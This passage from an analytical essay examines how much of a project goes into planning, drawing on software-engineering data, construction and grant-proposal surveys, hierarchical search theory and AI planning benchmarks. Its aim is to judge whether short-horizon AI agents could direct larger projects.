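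There is also evidence that workers can do well with very little context. On OS/360, Brooks's team gave every programmer all the project's material, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. Parnas taught the opposite, that programmers work best if they see only the interfaces to other people's parts. Brooks called this a "recipe for disaster" in 1975, and in 1995 he wrote that Parnas had been right. Giving workers little context may therefore be a good thing, provided somebody has chosen the interfaces well. In the process that Parnas and Clements describe, a senior designer writes each interface and negotiates it with the people who will build the part and those who will use it.

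### Four months of Writely and ten years of Scalyr

The need for this kind of knowledge may grow with the size of the project. In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, the software engineer Steve Newman compares two projects he helped lead. In 2005 he and two friends took about four months to build the first test version of Writely, which became Google Docs, with each building one part. They didn't think much about the big picture. Some of the work was hard, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it, but all three could keep the whole system in their heads, and they put off many problems until later.

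Scalyr, which Newman founded in 2011, took roughly 100 person-years over a decade. The system ran on thousands of servers and searched huge quantities of log data to find faults in web applications. Fixing problems one at a time would have overwhelmed the team, so someone had to look through a month of them and find one change that would prevent a whole category. Newman thinks he could not have done this in 2005, before he had stumbled through large projects at Google.

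Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the company decided that its real advantage was processing a lot of data quickly and cheaply, which had been a minor detail of the original idea. It then planned and carried out several years of work to extend that advantage. This is a clear example of a plan that nobody could have written at the start, because the facts behind it came from years of building the product and trying to sell it. But this is one founder's recollection of a single company, and a wiser founder might have seen the advantage sooner.

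More generally, Newman argues that a programmer who finishes a subtask has written some code, but may also have learned a trick for testing, noticed something odd about the data, or picked up a small hint that will combine with twenty others to change the whole approach. If a separate agent does the subtask and then loses its memory, those lessons are lost. Written notes would save some of them, but it is hard to write down a hint whose importance will become clear only after the other twenty.

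In an earlier Second Thoughts essay, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, Newman writes that he often can't see at the start how a large project will come together. He might spend the first couple of weeks of a two-month project building rough versions of several approaches. That is about a quarter of the schedule, the same share as Royce's three months in twelve.

### When a rough plan is good enough

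These arguments set a high standard for plans. The best reply is that a plan need only be good enough to start, because the team can repair it with little work as it learns. For example, Writely's builders hardly planned at all, fixed problems as they arose, and had a product in four months. Redwood Research's massive software projects also started from an hour or two of guidance.

Whether the reply works depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose an early choice has a probability p of being wrong, and correcting it later would take R hours. Another P hours of planning or prototyping would reveal the mistake, if there is one, with probability q. The extra planning saves time on average if

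p × q × R > P

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the engineer has chosen the wrong format for phone numbers in the database move, and redoing the task takes 4 hours. If half a day of investigation would catch 90% of mistakes, it takes 4 hours and saves an average of 0.3 × 0.9 × 4, or about 1 hour, so the engineer should just start. With the same probabilities, if a wrong decision about which database gets a new address first means 80 hours of rework when corrected in the third week, a two-day trial takes 16 hours and saves nearly 22 on average.

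You can infer little about R from how difficult a piece of work is. Royce described whole departments of specialists working on orbital mechanics. Their work was hard, but it became a few lines of arithmetic in the program, and a programmer could correct their mistakes with a minor change. Problems with storage or timing, however, could force a redesign, because every part of the program shared the same storage and time.

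A mistake takes little work to fix when it shows up quickly and stays inside one part. Parnas and Clements tried to arrange this by dividing the work until each assignment was small enough to throw away and start again if its programmer left. A plan made of such pieces can contain many errors without much harm, as long as the interfaces between the pieces are sound.

A mistake is hard to correct when other work already depends on it, or when it becomes visible only after the parts are put together. At Scalyr, a search had to spread across thousands of servers and return in a fraction of a second, and seemingly minor changes to the code could ruin its speed. Some choices can't be reversed at all. If the database move loses a weekend's orders, for example, later programming can't recover them.

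Fixing a defect can also introduce another, and Brooks estimated in 1975 that the chance of this is 20 to 50%. If that chance, r, is the same for every fix, each original defect needs 1/(1 − r) fixes on average, or between 1.25 and 2. The extra fixes are tolerable for phone numbers, but they could double the time an 80-hour repair takes.

A planner can try to make later changes easy, but this takes planning too. Naur pointed out that someone has to design, build, test and describe every bit of flexibility, and that whether it is useful depends entirely on future events. Parnas and Clements wanted the requirements to list the likely changes, since nobody can make everything equally easy to change.

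AI agents strengthen the reply wherever a mistake mostly wastes labor. If agents can build a pilot overnight, a team loses little by throwing it away and could try three designs where Royce had the labor for only one. But the planner still has to learn from the pilots. If each agent's memory disappears with its version, the planner has only the notes and test results to learn from, and judging by Naur's compiler, some of the lessons will probably be lost.

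A good plan can be rough in most places and careful in a few. At Scalyr, Newman's team looked for the critical assumptions in its plan and found ways to check them early. This makes the longest planning step much shorter than working out every detail, but the planner has to know which assumptions are critical. The engineer who once lost a weekend's orders will spend the two-day trial on the weeks when both databases are running, while a new graduate might spend it on the phone numbers.

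## How much of human projects goes into planning

Royce, Brooks, Newman and Cotra all set aside roughly a quarter to a third of a project for planning or pilots, but they relied on experience or guesswork. Organizations that pay for software, buildings and research have kept better records. Most of these records cover total planning effort, with much less about the longest planning step, which matters more for an agent with a short time horizon.

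### Software projects

*Software Development Phasing & Schedule Growth Analysis* (Long, 2022) studied 1,128 reports from US Department of Defense contractors on how much effort each phase of a software project took. Requirements, architecture and design took about 30% of the labor, coding 40%, and integration and testing 30%. The split was similar for programs under 5,000 lines of code and programs over 250,000. These are averages, and individual projects varied widely.

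In 2008 Yang, He and colleagues analyzed 75 industrial projects from a Chinese database. Long compared the defense figures with several published splits, and Yang's was among the three closest.

COCOMO II, a well-known method for estimating software costs, puts the share lower. Its manual, by the USC Center for Software Engineering (2000), gives default percentages for each phase. For a project of 32,000 lines with average characteristics, these come to 7 units of labor for plans and requirements, 17 for product design, 25 for detailed design, 33 for coding and unit tests, 25 for integration and testing, and 12 for handing the system over. Plans, requirements and product design make up 24 of the 119 units, or 20%. The Center called the percentages provisional because it had too little data to check them. Most came from a 1981 book. Long's averages are better evidence, but COCOMO II's finer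 divisions give detail that the averages leave out.

Safety-critical software projects divide their time differently. The Shape of Code's *Project implementation time savings using coding agents* (2026) analyzes 289 of them. Coding took 32% of the time, and design, including reviews and inspections, took 10 to 15%. The design figure excludes requirements work, which tends to be a big job on these projects.

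Brooks's rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* is to spend one third of the schedule on planning, one sixth on coding and half on testing. He thought a third was more than most projects allowed, but barely enough for a solid specification, with no time for research into new techniques. His rule divides calendar time, while the other figures (except perhaps the safety-critical ones) divide labor, which accounts for much of the gap between his third and COCOMO II's fifth. In the 32,000-line project, plans, requirements and product design take 20% of the labor but 35% of the calendar time, because fewer people work on the project at the start.

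Neither percentage gives the longest planning step, because the same share of labor can be divided into short or long steps. The COCOMO II manual has an example of a 100,000-line system whose two early phases, under the manual's iterative model, would take 13 months and 140 person-months of labor, or an average of eleven people. If each person worked separately on a piece of the plan for a few days at a time, no step would last more than a few days. If one architect had to think about the same problem for the whole 13 months, the longest step would be about 2,000 hours.

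### Buildings and grant proposals

In construction, front-end planning is the work done before the owner commits to building, such as defining the scope and estimating the cost. The Construction Industry Institute's *Assessment of Effective Front End Planning Processes* reports that projects that did this well differed from others by 6 to 25% in cost and 6 to 39% in schedule. According to the institute's *CII Value Brochure 2019*, members report a return of $3 to $7 for every dollar they spend on front-end planning.

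Together, these figures imply planning's share of project cost. If planning saved 6% of the project's cost and returned seven times what was spent on it, planning took 0.9% of the project's cost. If it saved 25% and returned three times what was spent, its share was 8.3%. This estimate is crude because the returns are members' own reports, in a brochure that promotes the Institute's methods, and the savings are from comparing good planning with worse planning. The estimate also leaves out the cost of most of the engineers' detailed drawings, which come after the decision to build.

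Grant proposals are partly plans, and researchers have measured how long they take to prepare. In *On the time spent preparing grant proposals*, Herbert, Barnett and colleagues (2013) surveyed 285 Australian medical researchers who had submitted 632 proposals to the country's main health research funder in 2012. A proposal took 34 working days on average, counting everyone who worked on it. The funder received 3,727 proposals and funded 731 of them. Preparing all 3,727 took an estimated 550 working years.

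The grants run for one to five years. Suppose a typical project lasts three years and employs the equivalent of one full-time researcher, with 230 working days in a year. Then:

one proposal ÷ one project = 34 / (3 × 230) = 4.9%

all proposals ÷ all funded projects = 550 / (3 × 731) = 25%

A team of three would cut these to 1.6% and 8.4%. Comparing costs gives similar percentages without a guess about team size. The researchers' time cost AU$66 million, or 14% of the funding budget, and the part spent on successful proposals was about 3% of the budget. In *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found almost the same in Britain, where applying and reviewing together cost 3% of the sum requested, or 13% after allowing for rejected bids. Applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the people they surveyed responded.

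The lower figures are the right measure of how long it takes to plan a project, because a planner who has written one proposal has a plan, whether or not anyone funds it. The higher figures measure how much planning a country pays for per project carried out.

| Source | Sample | Unit | What counts as planning | Planning share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1,128 US defense software reports | Labor | Requirements, architecture, design | 30% |
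| USC Center for Software Engineering | Default values, 32,000 lines | Labor | Requirements, product design | 20% |
| USC Center for Software Engineering | Same | Calendar time | Same | 35% |
| The Shape of Code | 289 safety-critical projects | Logged time | Design and its reviews | 10–15% |
| Brooks | Rule of thumb | Calendar time | Work up to a detailed specification | 33% |
| Construction Industry Institute | Members' reports | Money (implied) | Work before the decision to build | 1–8% |
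| Herbert and colleagues | 632 proposals | Labor, one researcher for three years | One proposal | 5% of the project |
| Herbert and colleagues | 3,727 proposals, 731 funded | Same | All proposals, including rejected ones | 25% of the project |
| Pollitt and colleagues | 1,330 survey responses | Money | One application and its review | 3% of the sum requested |

By these figures, planning makes up between a few percent and about a third of a project, excluding rejected proposals. Planning a building or writing a single grant proposal can fairly be called "much shorter" than carrying out the work. The phrase overstates the difference for software, where execution takes only two to four times as long as planning.

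### How long one planner works on a proposal

The grant surveys come closest to measuring the longest planning step, because one person does most of the work on a proposal. In Australia, lead researchers spent 27 of the 38 days that a new proposal took. In Britain, the median lead applicant spent 25 days.

Much of the time spent on a proposal isn't planning. *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It* reports the hours one researcher logged on several proposals. Each took 80 to 100 hours, and recycling an old one saved almost nothing because the research plan was only a fraction of the work. Pollitt and colleagues found that applicants spent 14% of their time on research design, 14% on background reading and preliminary data, and 30% on writing the case for support. If lead applicants divided their 25 days the same way, they spent about 25 hours on design alone, or about 100 hours on all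 three. The 40-hour horizon of recent AI systems falls between these two figures. The 100 hours is an upper bound on the longest step, since the applicant could have delegated some of the reading.

The British survey also has some evidence on whether planning time grows with project size, which largely determines how large a project can be planned within a short horizon. Pollitt and colleagues sorted applications into four groups by grant value and found that planning time hardly grew. The median was 15 days for the smallest grants, 20 for the two middle groups and 15 for the largest. However, everyone applying to a scheme fills in much the same form, and a proposal for a large project may describe the work in less detail.

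The application form affects how long applicants take. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* reports that applicants took about seven days on average when another Australian funder asked for short proposals. Those grants were about a tenth as large, so the short form may not be the whole explanation.

Long also found that large and small programs had a similar split. If planning took a third of the work at every level of a work breakdown, its share would rise as projects got bigger and needed more levels, and the defense reports show no such rise. But a constant share fits two other explanations about equally well: a fixed 3-hour planning step at every node, or a single enormous one at the top.

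### Planning that nobody logs as planning

Timesheets often record which phase a project is in rather than what people are working on. As Zelkowitz (1988) noted, the waterfall model assumes that all work of one type happens in the phase of that name. COCOMO II has separate tables for what people do within each phase, which can be used to estimate how much planning happens late. In the 32,000-line project, work on requirements and product design takes about 22 units of labor, of which 13.5 fall within the two planning phases. The other 9 or so, about 40%, come during programming and testing.

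Two fifths of the planning happens after the planning phases. But those phases also include management, writing manuals and a little programming, so planning is about the same share of the labor whether counted by activity (19%) or by phase (20%). In the manual's iterative model, where a team designs and builds in rounds, more than half of the requirements and design work comes after the planning phases.

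Abandoned plans are a bigger gap in the data. Records of software and construction projects usually start with an approved plan, so they leave out rejected designs and projects that owners dropped after a feasibility study. Herbert and colleagues could count rejected proposals because the funder kept them all, and including them multiplied the planning share by five.

The planning share also leaves out the planners' earlier careers. COCOMO II adjusts its early estimates for a team's experience with the type of application, the programming language and the platform. A team with three months or less of experience needs 1.59 times the normal effort and a team with six years needs 0.62 times, so the first team is expected to need about two and a half times as much labor as the second. But the method multiplies the whole project's effort by these numbers before dividing it into phases, so both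 teams get the same planning share.

Counting those years of experience as planning would increase planning's share of the work. The engineer in the database example learned from two earlier moves. If each took 160 hours, including them would raise planning from 32 hours to 352, more than the project itself. If those 320 hours were divided among twenty later projects, they would add only 16 hours to each. Companies don't do this calculation because they hire people who already have the experience.

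### Reeves and the compiler

In the 1992 essay *What Is Software Design?*, the programmer Jack Reeves argued that writing source code is part of design, though most people count it as construction. In other kinds of engineering, a finished design is a set of documents complete enough for someone else to build the product. In software, the source code is the first document that complete, because programmers working from a software design document still have many decisions to make. A compiler then builds the program from the source code quickly and at almost no cost.

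If Reeves is right, programming is design, and so are testing and debugging, because they are how programmers find out whether the design works. Nearly everything a software team does would then be planning, and the only execution would be the build, which a computer does in minutes.

The 32,000-line COCOMO II project shows how much depends on the boundary:

| Planning ends after | Planning share of labor | Planning ÷ remaining work |
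|---|---|---|
| Plans and requirements | 6% | 0.06 |
| Product design | 20% | 0.25 |
| Detailed design | 41% | 0.70 |
| Coding and unit tests | 69% | 2.2 |
| Integration and testing | 90% | 8.9 |

Planning can make up 6% or 90% of the same project's timesheet, depending on which tasks count as planning. The remaining 10% in the last row is installation, training and converting old data.

Reeves had a good explanation of why programming is so hard to schedule, but his boundary between planning and execution is the wrong one for deciding whether an agent can direct other agents. A plan for a compiler has to settle everything, while a plan for people or AI agents can stop much earlier because they can fill gaps. The most suitable boundary in the table is the end of product design, which puts planning at about 20%. By then, under the COCOMO II definitions, the team has specified the interfaces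 between units that one person can write, typically 100 to 300 instructions each, which is close to a work breakdown with leaf tasks.

The boundary between planning and execution also moves as the workers improve. If an agent can turn a page of description into a working unit, nobody needs to write the detailed design for it, and the plan gets shorter. But planning's share of the project can still rise, because execution gets shorter too. The Shape of Code considers a case where coding agents cut coding time by 90% and testing time by half. Long's split gives 30 units to planning, 40 to coding and 30 to testing. The cuts would reduce coding to 4 units and testing to 15, which would raise planning's share from 30% to 61%. A high share may therefore mean only that execution takes less time.

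### Whether slow planning makes projects go better

Bent Flyvbjerg, who has spent decades collecting data on large projects, is the best-known advocate of long planning. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), he and the journalist Dan Gardner advise project leaders to think slowly and act fast. Of the more than 16,000 projects in his database, only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

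Those numbers show that plans are usually wrong about cost or time. They don't compare projects with long and short planning periods, so they can't show that slow planning causes success. The book's case for slow planning rests mainly on individual stories and on the sensible argument that changing a drawing costs much less than changing a half-built tunnel, and that a long construction period leaves more time for something to go wrong. An earlier study of transport projects by Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2004) found that cost overruns grew by about 4.6 percentage points for each year between the decision to build and the opening. This supports building quickly but is little evidence for planning slowly, and some of those projects probably took longer because they were already in trouble.

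Long has more direct evidence, from 308 defense projects with both an initial and a final report. Projects whose schedules grew by more than the average spent 21% of their effort on requirements and design, while those that finished on time or early spent 32%. Long, Drylie and colleagues later reported in *An Assessment of Rules of Thumb for Software Phase Management* (2024) that the pattern held across military services, development methods and project sizes.

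This is only a correlation, and part of it could be arithmetic, because overruns in later work shrink the early share. Suppose a project spends 32 hours on early work and expects to spend 68 on the rest, but the rest takes 120. The early share falls from 32% to 21% even though the team did just as much early work. Long found that the average split changed little between initial and final reports, so arithmetic probably isn't the whole explanation. Competent teams may also plan more and build better, and a customer who knows what it wants makes both easier.

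More planning time doesn't always help. Herbert and colleagues found that spending longer on a proposal did not raise its chance of funding. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015), a survey of 195 American astronomers and psychologists, found the same. But reviewers judged the proposals before anyone had done the research, so these findings are not evidence about how well the projects would have gone.

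The argument about costs is also weaker for software than for tunnels. The Shape of Code found that in an avionics project with about 7,500 logged fixes, mistakes found several phases later took only slightly longer to fix. Who fixed a mistake affected the time more than when it was found. But most of the fixes took minutes, and an average over thousands of small corrections is weak evidence about the rare bad decision that forces a redesign.

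If Flyvbjerg is right, good planning takes little labor but a lot of time. At the film studio Pixar, one of his examples, a small team makes a rough version of a film from drawings and temporary voices, shows it to colleagues and revises it, typically about eight times, before the expensive animation begins. Suppose five people plan a film for two years and 200 people then make it in one. Planning takes less than 5% of the labor but two thirds of the calendar time. Because the planners needed two years and eight rough versions to find a story that worked, the film would be harder for a short-horizon planner to direct than it looks from the share of labor alone.

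## When finding a plan takes longer than carrying it out

Pixar's planners knew how to make a rough version of a film, but they needed about eight because nobody could tell in advance which story would work. AI researchers treat this kind of planning as a search, and their theory helps explain when the search takes longer than carrying out the plan.

In this theory, a problem has a starting state, a goal and a set of possible actions. *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning* (Knoblock, 1994) defines an action by its preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and its effects, the changes it makes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Such a plan is more detailed than one for human workers, who can choose most of the individual actions themselves.

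Suppose there are three possible actions at each step and the only solution takes 20 steps. A planner with no idea which actions help may have to try all 3^20 sequences, or about 3.5 billion. Trying them all at one second per sequence would take about 110 years, while carrying out the solution at one second per step would take 20 seconds.

Now suppose the planner knows what the state should be after 5, 10 and 15 steps. The plan then splits into four stretches of five steps, the last ending at the final goal. Each stretch has 3^5 = 243 possible sequences, so the planner has to try at most 4 × 243 = 972, which takes about 16 minutes.

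For b choices at each step, a solution of n steps and a known goal every k steps:

blind search = b^n

search with known goals = (n/k) × b^k

If the solution is 40 steps long instead of 20, blind search rises to about 12 billion billion sequences, while the search with known goals only doubles, to 1,944. Under certain assumptions, dividing a problem this way makes the search grow in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially. In *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving* (1993), Montgomery and Durfee credit this discovery to Richard Korf's 1987 work and to Knoblock's *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* (1991).

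A huge search doesn't necessarily need a planner with a long time horizon. A million workers could divide up the 3.5 billion sequences and finish in under an hour, and none of them would need to know what the others had tried. The total planning effort would be enormous, but the longest planning step would be short. The thinking that makes the search smaller may be hard to divide among workers.

### Where the intermediate goals come from

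The count of 972 sequences leaves out the search for the intermediate goals. A hierarchical planner finds these goals by first solving a simplified version of the problem. In one of Knoblock's examples, a robot has to move boxes between rooms. The planner can ignore the doors at first, work out which rooms the boxes should pass through, and add the steps for opening the doors later. If the simplified version of the 20-step problem takes four steps, again with three choices at each, finding the goals adds at most 3^4 = 81 sequences, which brings the total to 1,053.

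A planner can repeat this over several levels. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calculate the search needed for d levels when everything goes well:

total search = b^k × (k^d − 1) / (k − 1)

This is the formula for total planning in a work breakdown, with b^k sequences in place of the c hours for each act of planning. It gives a mathematical basis for the claim that planning can stay a fixed share of the work however large the project gets. In Montgomery and Durfee's result for many agents working at once, search time grows only with the logarithm of the solution's length, much as each extra level of the work breakdown added just 3 hours to the team time.

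But someone has to decide what to ignore. Doors are a detail if the robot only has to move boxes. If the goal is to close a particular door, the robot may need a route to it, so the door belongs in the simplified problem. Knoblock (1990), in *Learning Abstraction Hierarchies for Problem Solving*, wrote that finding good simplifications is difficult even for people. Designers usually made them by hand, a process he later called "largely a black art".

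Knoblock's program, ALPINE, took between 0.3 and 4.5 seconds to produce a set of simplifications for a problem. It could do this because it had a complete list of the possible actions and their effects, which the engineer moving the database does not have.

Sometimes the obvious intermediate goals don't work well. For a 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube, these goals are to put the pieces in place one after another, but Korf (1985) observed that every known method had to undo some of them along the way. Korf's program searched for useful sequences of moves in advance and stored them, so most of the searching was done before it received a scrambled cube.

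### A million moves from three lines

The Tower of Hanoi is the opposite case, where the plan is tiny and the execution is long. The player has to move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, or twelve days at one move per second. The procedure for any number of disks fits in three lines:

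1. Move all but the largest disk to the spare peg, using this procedure.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other disks on top of it, using this procedure.

The same three lines work for 40 disks, which would take about 35,000 years to move. They work because small disks can be moved without disturbing the larger ones underneath, so each intermediate goal stays achieved as long as needed. AI agents have completed the 20-disk version, but they were given the procedure in advance. People new to the puzzle tend to start by trial and error and often find the recursive method only with practice.

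According to *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, good intermediate goals make the space of possible sequences exponentially smaller, but how much searching they save depends on how much of that space the planner would otherwise have searched. Few planners search all of it. In the 20-step example, a planner who could always rule out one of the three actions would have about a million sequences to try rather than 3.5 billion. Blind search is therefore an upper limit, and an experienced planner may search far less.

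### When a high-level plan can't be completed

The favorable formula assumes that the planner never has to revise its high-level plan. Bacchus and Yang call this the downward refinement property. A hierarchy has it if, whenever the problem is solvable, the planner can fill in the details of every high-level plan without changing that plan. They wrote that this requirement is strong and that hierarchies don't often meet it in practice.

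Suppose the engineer needs 3 hours to choose an overall approach to the database move and 2 hours to plan each of its three parts: copying the records, changing the website and making the final switchover. If every approach could be completed, planning would take 9 hours.

The engineer first considers copying everything over a weekend, while customers can't change their details. After 5 hours of planning, the engineer rejects this approach because the copying would run until Tuesday. The engineer then considers moving the customers in batches. The plans for the copying and the website look fine, but while planning the switchover, the engineer discovers an invoicing program that has to find every customer in one database, and nobody at the company can change it. Planning this second approach takes another 9 hours. Finally, the engineer decides to keep all the customers in both databases and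 send each new address to both. All three parts of this plan work, and planning them also takes 9 hours.

The planning has taken 23 hours instead of 9, though the longest step is still only 3 hours. A planner with a short horizon could do each step, but whoever chooses the third approach needs to know why the first two failed, or they may waste another day on a different way of splitting up the customers.

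Bacchus and Yang also modeled how much search time backtracking adds on average. Each plan at one level has B possible versions at the next level down, and p is the probability that a given plan can be extended by one more level. If p is 1, there is no backtracking. If p is below 1/B, many plans are bad, but they fail almost immediately, so the search is still fairly short. The search takes longest when p is between these values, because a bad plan can be extended through several levels before it fails. If B is 10 and p is 0.5, each extra level multiplies the search by roughly pB, or five.

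Real hierarchies rarely benefit from the quick searches possible at very low p, because B is usually large. In experiments with two planning programs, searching with a hierarchy was sometimes slower than searching without one. The model also suggests that likely failures are usually better placed near the top, where little work depends on them yet. Newman's team at Scalyr did something like this by checking its critical assumptions early.

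In the model, failures are independent. This assumption is too pessimistic for an engineer who learns about the invoicing program and rules out every similar approach at once. It may be about right for a series of agents that each start afresh with poor notes.

Even when a plan can be completed, it saves little searching if its parts interact. If two of the five-step stretches in the first example affect each other, the planner has to search them together, checking up to 3^10 = 59,049 sequences instead of 486. If all four interact, the number rises back to as many as 3.5 billion.

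### How errors add up across many plans

People backtrack only when they notice that a plan won't work. Suppose each act of planning is right 95% of the time and nobody repairs the errors. The 160-hour project in the earlier work breakdown has 9 acts of planning, so the chance that all of them are right is 0.95^9, or 63%. The 1,280-hour project has 73, so its chance is 0.95^73, or about 2%, however well the workers do the leaf tasks.

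Review changes these numbers greatly. The table is based on the assumptions that reviewers catch a fixed share of the errors and that the corrected plans are right.

| Acts of planning | No repair | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 63% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 73 | 2% | 69% | 96% |
| 585 | Almost 0% | 5% | 75% |

Repairs can be affordable even when they come late. Suppose people notice every bad plan, but only after finishing all the work beneath it, and then have to do that work again. At each level of the tree:

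expected hours for a job = (3 + 8 × expected hours for each part) / 0.95

The expected time for a job is (3 + 8t)/0.95 hours, where 3 is the hours spent planning it, 8 is the number of parts, t is the expected hours per part, and dividing by 0.95 allows for repeated attempts. Starting from leaf tasks of 2.5 hours, this gives 24 hours for the smallest jobs that need a plan, 207 for the next level and 1,747 for the whole project. Without errors, the project would take 1,499 hours, so late repairs add 17% on average. The added time varies a lot between projects, because one in twenty has to start again from the top at least once.

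A team of copies of one AI system may find it harder to notice errors, since the reviewer could have the same blind spots as the planner. The table would then be too optimistic.

### Mathematics as the hard case

One reader replied to Ngo's post that in mathematics, the hard part is often finding the right way to break a problem into parts. The reader thought an AI that reasoned like an average mathematics undergraduate, only vastly faster, could probably do a year of a mathematician's work, but doubted it could do fifty years' worth. Extra speed lets a planner try more sequences of steps, but it doesn't directly supply the idea that makes most of them unnecessary.

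The Jacobian conjecture shows how large the gap between finding and checking can be. It dates from 1939 and is about polynomial maps, which move each point to a new position using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can reverse the first one.

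In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with Anthropic's Claude Fable. Human Progress' *AI Helps Disprove 87-Year-Old Mathematical Conjecture* reports that it is only 216 characters long. The mathematician John Baez (2026) described how to check it with a computer. In his version, the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place. The map can't be reversed because there is no way to tell which of the three points to go back to. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, had a version that passed the proof checker Isabelle within about a day.

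Mathematicians searched for a counterexample for less than the full 87 years, since they spent decades trying to prove the conjecture. A counterexample also isn't quite a plan. But as in the 20-step problem, someone who has the answer can use it almost at once, while someone without it may not know where to look.

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof took a lot of work even after the main idea was in place. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it has 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several proof checkers the day after the announcement.

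In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an account by Alpöge that resembles hierarchical planning. Alpöge wanted to combine two ideas that worked together in a much simpler "toy" setting, and found the part of the real problem that corresponded to that setting. Claude then did much of the rest, including suggesting how long a crucial chain of constructions should be. The account's timeline covers 41 days, beginning with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October.

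Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* that AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician guided the work over several months. Alpöge's account supports Marcus on who chose the direction, but it also describes Claude as far ahead near the end, so it is hard to say who supplied the plan.

The proof weakens the idea that finding a decomposition for a famous problem will still have to take decades. It doesn't really contradict the reader who replied to Ngo, since Claude reasons far better than an average undergraduate. We can't tell the length of the longest planning step from the 41-day timeline, because nobody has published how long any single piece of thinking took.

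### AI models on planning puzzles

AI models have become much better at the kind of search that Knoblock studied. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight categories, such as stacking blocks, running an elevator and delivering packages. Each problem came with a formal description of every action, its preconditions and its effects. The models had one attempt and no tools, and a program checked whether each plan worked. For comparison, three specialized planning programs had up to 30 minutes per problem.

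| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows results after the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "drive" with random strings. Gemini still recognized four of the categories from their structure, so it may have remembered useful strategies for those. In the four it didn't recognize, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names, so memory of familiar puzzles can't explain most of its success.

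Some of the plans were very long, including a correct 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced for an elevator. But a long plan can be easy to find if it repeats a simple procedure, as in the Tower of Hanoi. In the block-stacking problems, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, which wastes moves but avoids most of the search.

The models were strongest where the actions were repetitive. Gemini solved all 45 problems about collecting spanners to tighten nuts, and 44 of the 45 about making sandwiches for children with allergies. It solved only 16 of the 45 about coordinating planetary rovers, and 15 of the 45 in Sokoban, where an agent has to push boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. The best planning programs solved 34 of the rover problems and 22 of the Sokoban ones. Sokoban is probably difficult because one bad push can make the rest of the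 plan impossible.

These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current systems may well do better. The results are strong evidence against the view that language models can't plan, but the test provides all the information needed to solve the problem. Someone planning a new product has to find out what actions are possible and what each one will do. The models also used far more computing power than the planning programs, which ran on a single processor and solved some problems in seconds.

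### What makes a project's plan cheap or dear to find

The amount of work in a project is a poor guide to how hard its plan is to find. A thousand identical houses may take millions of hours to build, but the builder can reuse the plan for the first one, adjusting it for the ground under each house. A new algorithm may take a day to program and years to discover. The earlier estimates of how planning time grows with execution time may therefore apply only to projects that become more complicated as they get bigger.

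A plan takes less time to find when somebody already knows good intermediate goals, which is why an online shop is easy to divide up. It also helps if later work doesn't force changes to finished parts. Programmers can improve a shop's stock page without changing its checkout, but at Scalyr a small change in one place could slow down every search. Each such connection between parts is another reason a reasonable high-level plan may fail later.

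Quick tests, like those Redwood's agents had, also make a plan faster to find, even when the planner has little idea what will work. Scalyr had no quick way to test what its real advantage was, and adding planners could not have given it one.

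## How much experience a planner needs, and whether it can be borrowed

People who know good intermediate goals have usually learned them on earlier projects. It matters how similar those projects have to be to the new one. Someone who had built other kinds of software but never moved a database might have planned the database move nearly as well as the engineer who had done two, while someone who had only run building sites probably couldn't have planned it. An AI system can't be trusted to plan anything new if a planner needs experience of almost the same job, but it may already have plenty of relevant experience if working in the same field is enough.

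### Designers thinking aloud

Psychologists have studied this by asking people to think aloud while they design something. In 1981, Robin Jeffries and three colleagues compared a few experienced software designers with a few undergraduates who had taken programming courses. Both groups had to design a book-indexing program that reads the text and a list of terms, then prints the terms alphabetically with the pages on which each appears.

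Both groups started by dividing the problem into parts. The experts tended to work through a whole level of the design before going deeper, and they compared alternative solutions. The undergraduates divided the problem less thoroughly and often took the first solution that came to mind. Lack of technical knowledge probably doesn't explain much of this difference. Atwood and Jeffries, who analyzed two experts on the same task in *Studies in Plan Construction II* (1980), had chosen the task because undergraduate techniques were enough for a reasonable design.

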